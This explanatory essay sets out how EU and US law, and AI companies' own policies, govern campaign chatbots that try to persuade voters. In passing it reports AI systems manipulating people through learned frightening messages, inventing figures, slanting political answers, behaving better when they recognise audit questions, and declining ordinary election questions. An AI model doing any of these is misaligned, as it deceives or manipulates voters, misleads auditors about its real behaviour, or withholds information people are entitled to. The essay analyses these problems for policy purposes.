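The main European law is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited manipulation by an AI system, but only if it meets three conditions. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies both to the firm that supplies a chatbot and to the campaign that uses it.

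A campaign chatbot could easily meet the condition about technique. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, since a model can learn it from its training data or from human feedback. If a campaign's reward model kept selecting drafts that frightened tenants, the campaign couldn't defend itself just by showing that no employee had asked for such drafts. It would have a better defence if the behaviour was incidental and the campaign had taken reasonable precautions.

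The Commission is fairly lenient about accidental falsehoods if the developer has warned users and built in safeguards. But this applies only when the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive purposes, and the Commission gives elections as an example. A campaign whose chatbot invents housing figures therefore has a weaker excuse than a company whose general assistant gets a figure wrong.

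Impaired judgement is harder to establish. Under the guidelines, lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is transparent, gives accurate information and leaves people free to evaluate it. Regulators can ask whether a technique is likely to impair the judgement of an average member of the targeted group, or of a specific individual if the messages are highly personalised, without proving that a particular voter changed her mind. Persuasion experiments are little help to them, because a 9-point shift in average opinion doesn't show whether people's judgement got worse, and someone who changes her mind because of an accurate figure may be better informed.

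The requirement of significant harm would rule out most cases. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and treats damage to society mainly as something that can compound them. Voting for a candidate because of a misleading message doesn't fit any of these categories well. A regulator could argue that it matters how many people are affected and that voters can't take back their ballots. But the Commission also expects a significant effect on individuals, and it favours a narrow reading of the ban because fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that political profiling could affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm.

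Article 5 could apply if the chatbot told the tenant that the rent cap was certain to pass and that she could stop paying the increase now. If she believed it and lost her flat, the harm would be serious and easy to foresee. But that harm would come from bad advice about rent, and the ban would not address the effect on her vote.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof of impaired judgement. Heavy debt or temporary unemployment can count as such a situation, but loneliness can't. The ban might protect a tenant with large debts, although here too the campaign would have to cause significant harm or be likely to.

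### Disclosure

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A bot that texts voters as "Sam at the campaign" would have to reveal that it is an AI by the first exchange. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover this duty. They aren't binding, but according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

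Developers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks help software detect AI text, but a voter reading a message on her phone wouldn't notice them.

Organisations that use AI must also disclose deepfakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and emotion recognition, among other things, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. There is an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. It would cover a leaflet that an AI drafted and campaign staff approved. A private chat with one voter probably isn't a publication, so the rule on publications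 wouldn't apply to it.

Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot to reveal that it is trying to change someone's mind, although in experiments that warning reduced persuasion far more than an AI label did. Separate EU rules on political advertising partly fill the gap. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* reports that, since 10 October 2025, political advertisements have needed a clear label and a notice with details such as the sponsor's contact information. A voter who reads "political advertisement, paid for by the mayoral campaign" can work out that the chatbot is trying to persuade her.

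California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication and influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The wording seems to require deception about both the bot's identity and the content, so using a bot that posed as a person named Sam but gave accurate figures about a rent cap might not break the law. The law also defines "online" in terms of websites and apps, so it may not cover ordinary text messages.

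### Election systems as high-risk AI

The AI Act treats systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. This includes a chatbot built to win votes, but not tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans canvassers' routes. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them until 2 December 2027 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted that summer. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that launched a campaign chatbot before then could therefore keep selling it after the deadline without meeting them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act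 demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". People who want stricter rules for election AI could also call the delay cosmetic, because it does not make the requirements stricter.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. A general assistant doesn't become high-risk because a voter asks it about a ballot, even if its answer decides her vote. A firm that turns a general model into a campaign chatbot can become responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the amended law, the original developer must give that firm documents and technical access, unless the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives developers a reason to put such a restriction in their terms.

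### Personal data and targeting

The EU's strictest limits on a campaign chatbot come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which governs political advertising. It covers messages by or for political parties, candidates and campaign organisations, including those they produce in-house, so a campaign can't avoid it by running its own bot. When a campaign uses personal data to decide who receives an online political advertisement, it must meet three conditions:

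- The organisation responsible for the data collected it from the person herself.
- She gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting doesn't involve profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions.

Suppose the tenant filled in a form on the campaign's website and ticked a box agreeing to political messages based on her housing situation. The campaign could then send her its argument for the rent cap, but it couldn't buy a list of struggling tenants from a data broker. If she mentioned her daughter's asthma in a chat and the campaign used that to target her with an advertisement about damp housing, this could count as profiling with health data, which would be unlawful even with her consent.

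Chatbots also raise questions that the regulation wasn't written to answer. Under the regulation, targeting means using personal data to address an advertisement only to particular people or to exclude them. Picking tenants from a database to receive an advertisement clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a chatbot is targeting a voter if she starts the conversation and it adapts its replies to what she says. The regulation also doesn't define "online", so campaigns could argue over whether ordinary text messages count. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, was preparing guidelines on these provisions (EDPB, 2026).

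A party can still write to its members and subscribers under looser conditions. It can use only the data they provided when they signed up, and it can't use personal data to choose who gets which message. A newsletter sent to everyone on the list would qualify, but one with a different housing argument for each reader would not.

Campaigns that target people must disclose which groups they aimed at, what kinds of data they used and whether an AI system did the targeting. They must also publish a yearly assessment of the risks to people's rights. Data protection authorities monitor compliance and can use their existing powers against offenders.

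The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, also applies. TechRadar's *Targeting citizens based on their political views is illegal* reports that the EU's data protection supervisor enforced similar rules against the European Commission over an advertising campaign. The Commission had excluded people interested in keywords such as Brexit, Giorgia Meloni and Christian from seeing its advertisements. It had no record of how anyone voted, but the keywords revealed enough about people's politics to make the targeting unlawful. A campaign chatbot that guesses a voter's party from her vocabulary could be unlawful for the same reason.

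### Emotion recognition and companion chatbots

The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. This covers a chatbot that infers a tenant's worry from her heart rate or typing rhythm, but not one that infers it from the words "I can't sleep". The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is generally legal, but the organisation using it must tell people. The European Commission classifies most of these uses as high-risk, so stricter requirements will apply from December 2027.

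In effect, the law regulates how a system detects emotion more than how it uses it. Special rules apply to a campaign bot that uses pupil data from a headset, but not to one that reads distress from messages, even if the messages reveal more. Still, the Commission considers it manipulation to covertly read shoppers' emotions and sell to them when they are most likely to buy. The same reasoning would apply to a campaign that secretly waited until a voter was exhausted to make its appeal, though Article 5 would again require significant harm.

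Simulated affection is legal in the EU too. According to the Commission's guidelines, a companion app may use a human-like manner to hold people's attention if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. US states have started to regulate such apps more directly, but neither New York's law nor California's stops a companion chatbot from praising a political candidate. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law took effect in January 2026 and adds protections for children, including reminders to take a break.

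China has considered broader limits on emotional influence. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, providers could not use emotional traps to push people into unreasonable decisions or design a service to make users dependent. They would have to remind anyone who used the service for more than two hours to take a break. But the draft would also prohibit content that endangers national security or damages the national honour. Voters elsewhere might welcome a ban on emotional traps but not want their government to decide which political messages count as traps.

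### Calls, texts and free speech in the United States

The most important federal limit on AI campaigning in the US is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which prohibits most calls to mobile phones in an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice discouraging them from voting in the primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the act. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

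The Act also restricts automatic dialling systems, and regulators have applied that restriction to text messages. But in 2021 the Supreme Court limited it to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, and campaigns usually text numbers from a list of voters instead. A campaign therefore needs the tenant's consent before its AI can phone her, but it can usually text her the same words without consent.

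More than half of US states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Most of these laws either ban fabricated images, audio and video close to an election or require a label on them. They rarely affect a text chatbot that speaks openly for its own campaign. US campaigns can also use data more freely than campaigns in Europe, because the US has no general federal privacy law and many state privacy laws apply mainly to businesses.

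The First Amendment would make a broader ban difficult. Courts give political speech their strongest protection, and the government normally has to show that a law restricting speech because of its content is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lies don't automatically lose this protection. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive election deepfakes. A law against "emotionally manipulative" campaign messages would probably be even harder to defend in court, since candidates have long tried to make voters angry or afraid.

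Rules about how a message is delivered are easier to defend. When political consultants challenged the ban on robocalls to mobile phones, the Supreme Court in 2020 struck down an exception for collecting government debts but kept the ban. The Court has also upheld requirements to disclose who paid for an advertisement, and has indicated that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead people about how or when to vote. A narrow requirement that campaigns disclose their use of AI would therefore have a better chance in court than a ban on the AI's arguments.

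The law is less settled on whether a chatbot's words are protected speech when no person chose them. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of the company's chatbots as speech. A campaign's bot is harder to regulate because the campaign writes its instructions and uses it to deliver a political message.

### What AI companies allow

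The First Amendment restricts governments, so it does not prevent a company from refusing to let campaigns use its model. The three leading US developers have made different choices about campaign use. Their published rules change often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company | Political campaigning | Deception and manipulation | Persuasion in the safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
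| OpenAI | Prohibited (October 2025) | Bans manipulating or deceiving people | Tracked as a risk until April 2025, then removed |
| Anthropic | Permitted within limits, but no voter targeting (September 2025) | Bans deceiving voters and disrupting elections | Left out of the commitments (October 2024) |
| Google | No general ban (December 2024) | Bans impersonation and false claims about democratic processes when meant to deceive | Threshold for harmful manipulation since September 2025 |

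Anthropic used to ban all campaign and lobbying content, but in 2025 it relaxed the ban to allow more political discussion and research. Under the newer policy, a candidate could presumably use Claude to draft a speech about rents but not to tailor messages to individual voters. As worded, OpenAI's policy would prohibit the mayoral campaign's chatbot altogether, while Google's would allow it if it were honest.

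In their safety frameworks, AI companies set out which dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model and what they will do if they find them. Google's framework sets a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI once graded models for persuasion and rated GPT-4o a borderline medium risk. When it removed the category, it said it would handle the problem through its usage policies and by investigating misuse. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments.

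A company that leaves persuasion out of its own framework still has to deal with it in Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Its definition covers influence on large populations through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires these developers to assess serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code.

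AI companies enforce their own rules unevenly. The clearest known case involved Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democrat running for president. Supporters had it built on OpenAI's technology, and in January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer's account. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported banning accounts that ran covert influence operations. They have published much less about ordinary campaigns, which are harder to spot because a request for a persuasive paragraph about rent looks the same whether it comes from a student or a candidate's staff.

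The models also do not reliably refuse requests for political persuasion. In 2023 the Washington Post found that ChatGPT would write messages aimed at particular groups of voters despite OpenAI's ban. The persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 depended on commercial models to argue for candidates and policies. A campaign that lost its account could switch to an open model and run it on its own computers.

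### One campaign chatbot under both sets of rules

In the table, the mayoral campaign runs its chatbot first in an EU country and then in the US. The EU column assumes that the conversations count as online political advertising, and it leaves out national election law.

| What the campaign does | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts tenants chosen from a bought list | Illegal | Usually legal by text, but an AI voice call to a mobile phone needs consent |
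| Hides that the chatbot is an AI | Illegal unless it is obvious | Often legal, but California bans some deceptive uses |
| Says it is heartbroken about her rent | Legal in most cases | Legal |
| Targets her because of her daughter's asthma | Probably illegal, even with consent | Usually legal |
| Reads her stress from a headset | Must be disclosed, and health data needs a legal basis | Depends on state privacy law |
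| Gives a false figure for the rent cap | Article 5 applies only if significant harm is likely | Usually protected speech |
| Gives her the wrong election date on purpose | Article 5 is uncertain, but national law may forbid it | Many states prohibit it |
| Makes 25 accurate claims in nine minutes | Legal | Legal |

A campaign in Europe could follow the rules and still keep most of what makes a chatbot persuasive. It could use a poster or a general advertisement to invite people to chat, label the conversation, name the sponsor and give everyone the same well-prepared facts. It would lose targeting and personalisation, which added very little persuasive effect in the experiments. The rules therefore protect voters' privacy much more than they reduce the chatbot's effect on votes.

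In the US, the strictest limit on a political campaign's use of a chatbot to persuade voters may be its contract with an AI company. If the campaign uses OpenAI's model, its first message breaks the usage policy, even if the message is honest. If it uses an open model, the company rules discussed here don't apply, and it may even be legal for the chatbot to give a voter a false figure while expressing great sympathy.

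### Audits or restrictions

Rules for campaigns don't address a popular assistant that quietly favours one side. Auditors could check for this by posing as different kinds of users and repeatedly asking the assistant the same political questions. Such audits don't require anyone to agree on what counts as manipulation or to remove any speech.

The number of questions is manageable. Suppose auditors want to know whether an assistant recommends a rent cap more often to tenants than to landlords. For a good chance (80 percent) of detecting a true difference, they need roughly this many answers for each kind of user:

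*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average share of answers that recommend the cap, and *d* is the difference the auditors want to detect. If about half the answers recommend the cap, the auditors need 400 answers per group to detect a difference of 10 percentage points and 1,600 to detect one of 5 points. A program could collect these answers in a day and repeat the test after every update.

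European regulators already have some of the powers they would need. The 2026 amendments let the European Commission's AI Office order access to the systems it supervises directly, inspect company premises and appoint independent auditors. It directly supervises assistants whose developer also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers, journalists, election observers and rival candidates can request information about how a campaign targeted people with political advertising.

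Audits would still miss a lot. An auditor's new account has no memory of earlier conversations, so it won't get the same answers as a voter who has used the model for two years. A company might recognise the test questions and make its model behave better on them. Auditors also can't see a campaign's private texts unless voters share them or the law requires the campaign to keep records. Finally, someone has to judge which differences between answers show bias and which are reasonable, and both parties will distrust whoever makes that decision.

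People who want broader restrictions argue that these gaps are too large, because an election may be over by the time an audit finds that a model is slanted. They say a ban on personalised political messages, or on AI that contacts voters at all, would be simpler to understand and wouldn't depend on detecting manipulation as it happens.

But broad restrictions would also deprive voters of useful information. In 2024 Google had its Gemini chatbot decline many election questions, which avoided mistakes but left people to look elsewhere for basic facts about candidates. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU before the new regulation took effect, saying its requirements were unworkable. That spares people some targeting but removes a cheap way for little-known candidates to reach them. A ban on campaign chatbots could hurt the same candidates, since their better-known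 rivals can rely on television and press coverage.

The evidence on persuasion makes a general ban hard to justify. The large effects come from conversations that people chose or were paid to have, and both accurate and false claims can produce them. There is a stronger case for restricting lies about how to vote, bots that pose as people, and the use of sensitive data without permission. It would also make sense to require campaigns to keep records of their chatbots' instructions and conversations, so that auditors could examine them when a voter complains. These records would contain voters' political opinions and private troubles, so campaigns would have to store them securely and delete them after a fixed period.
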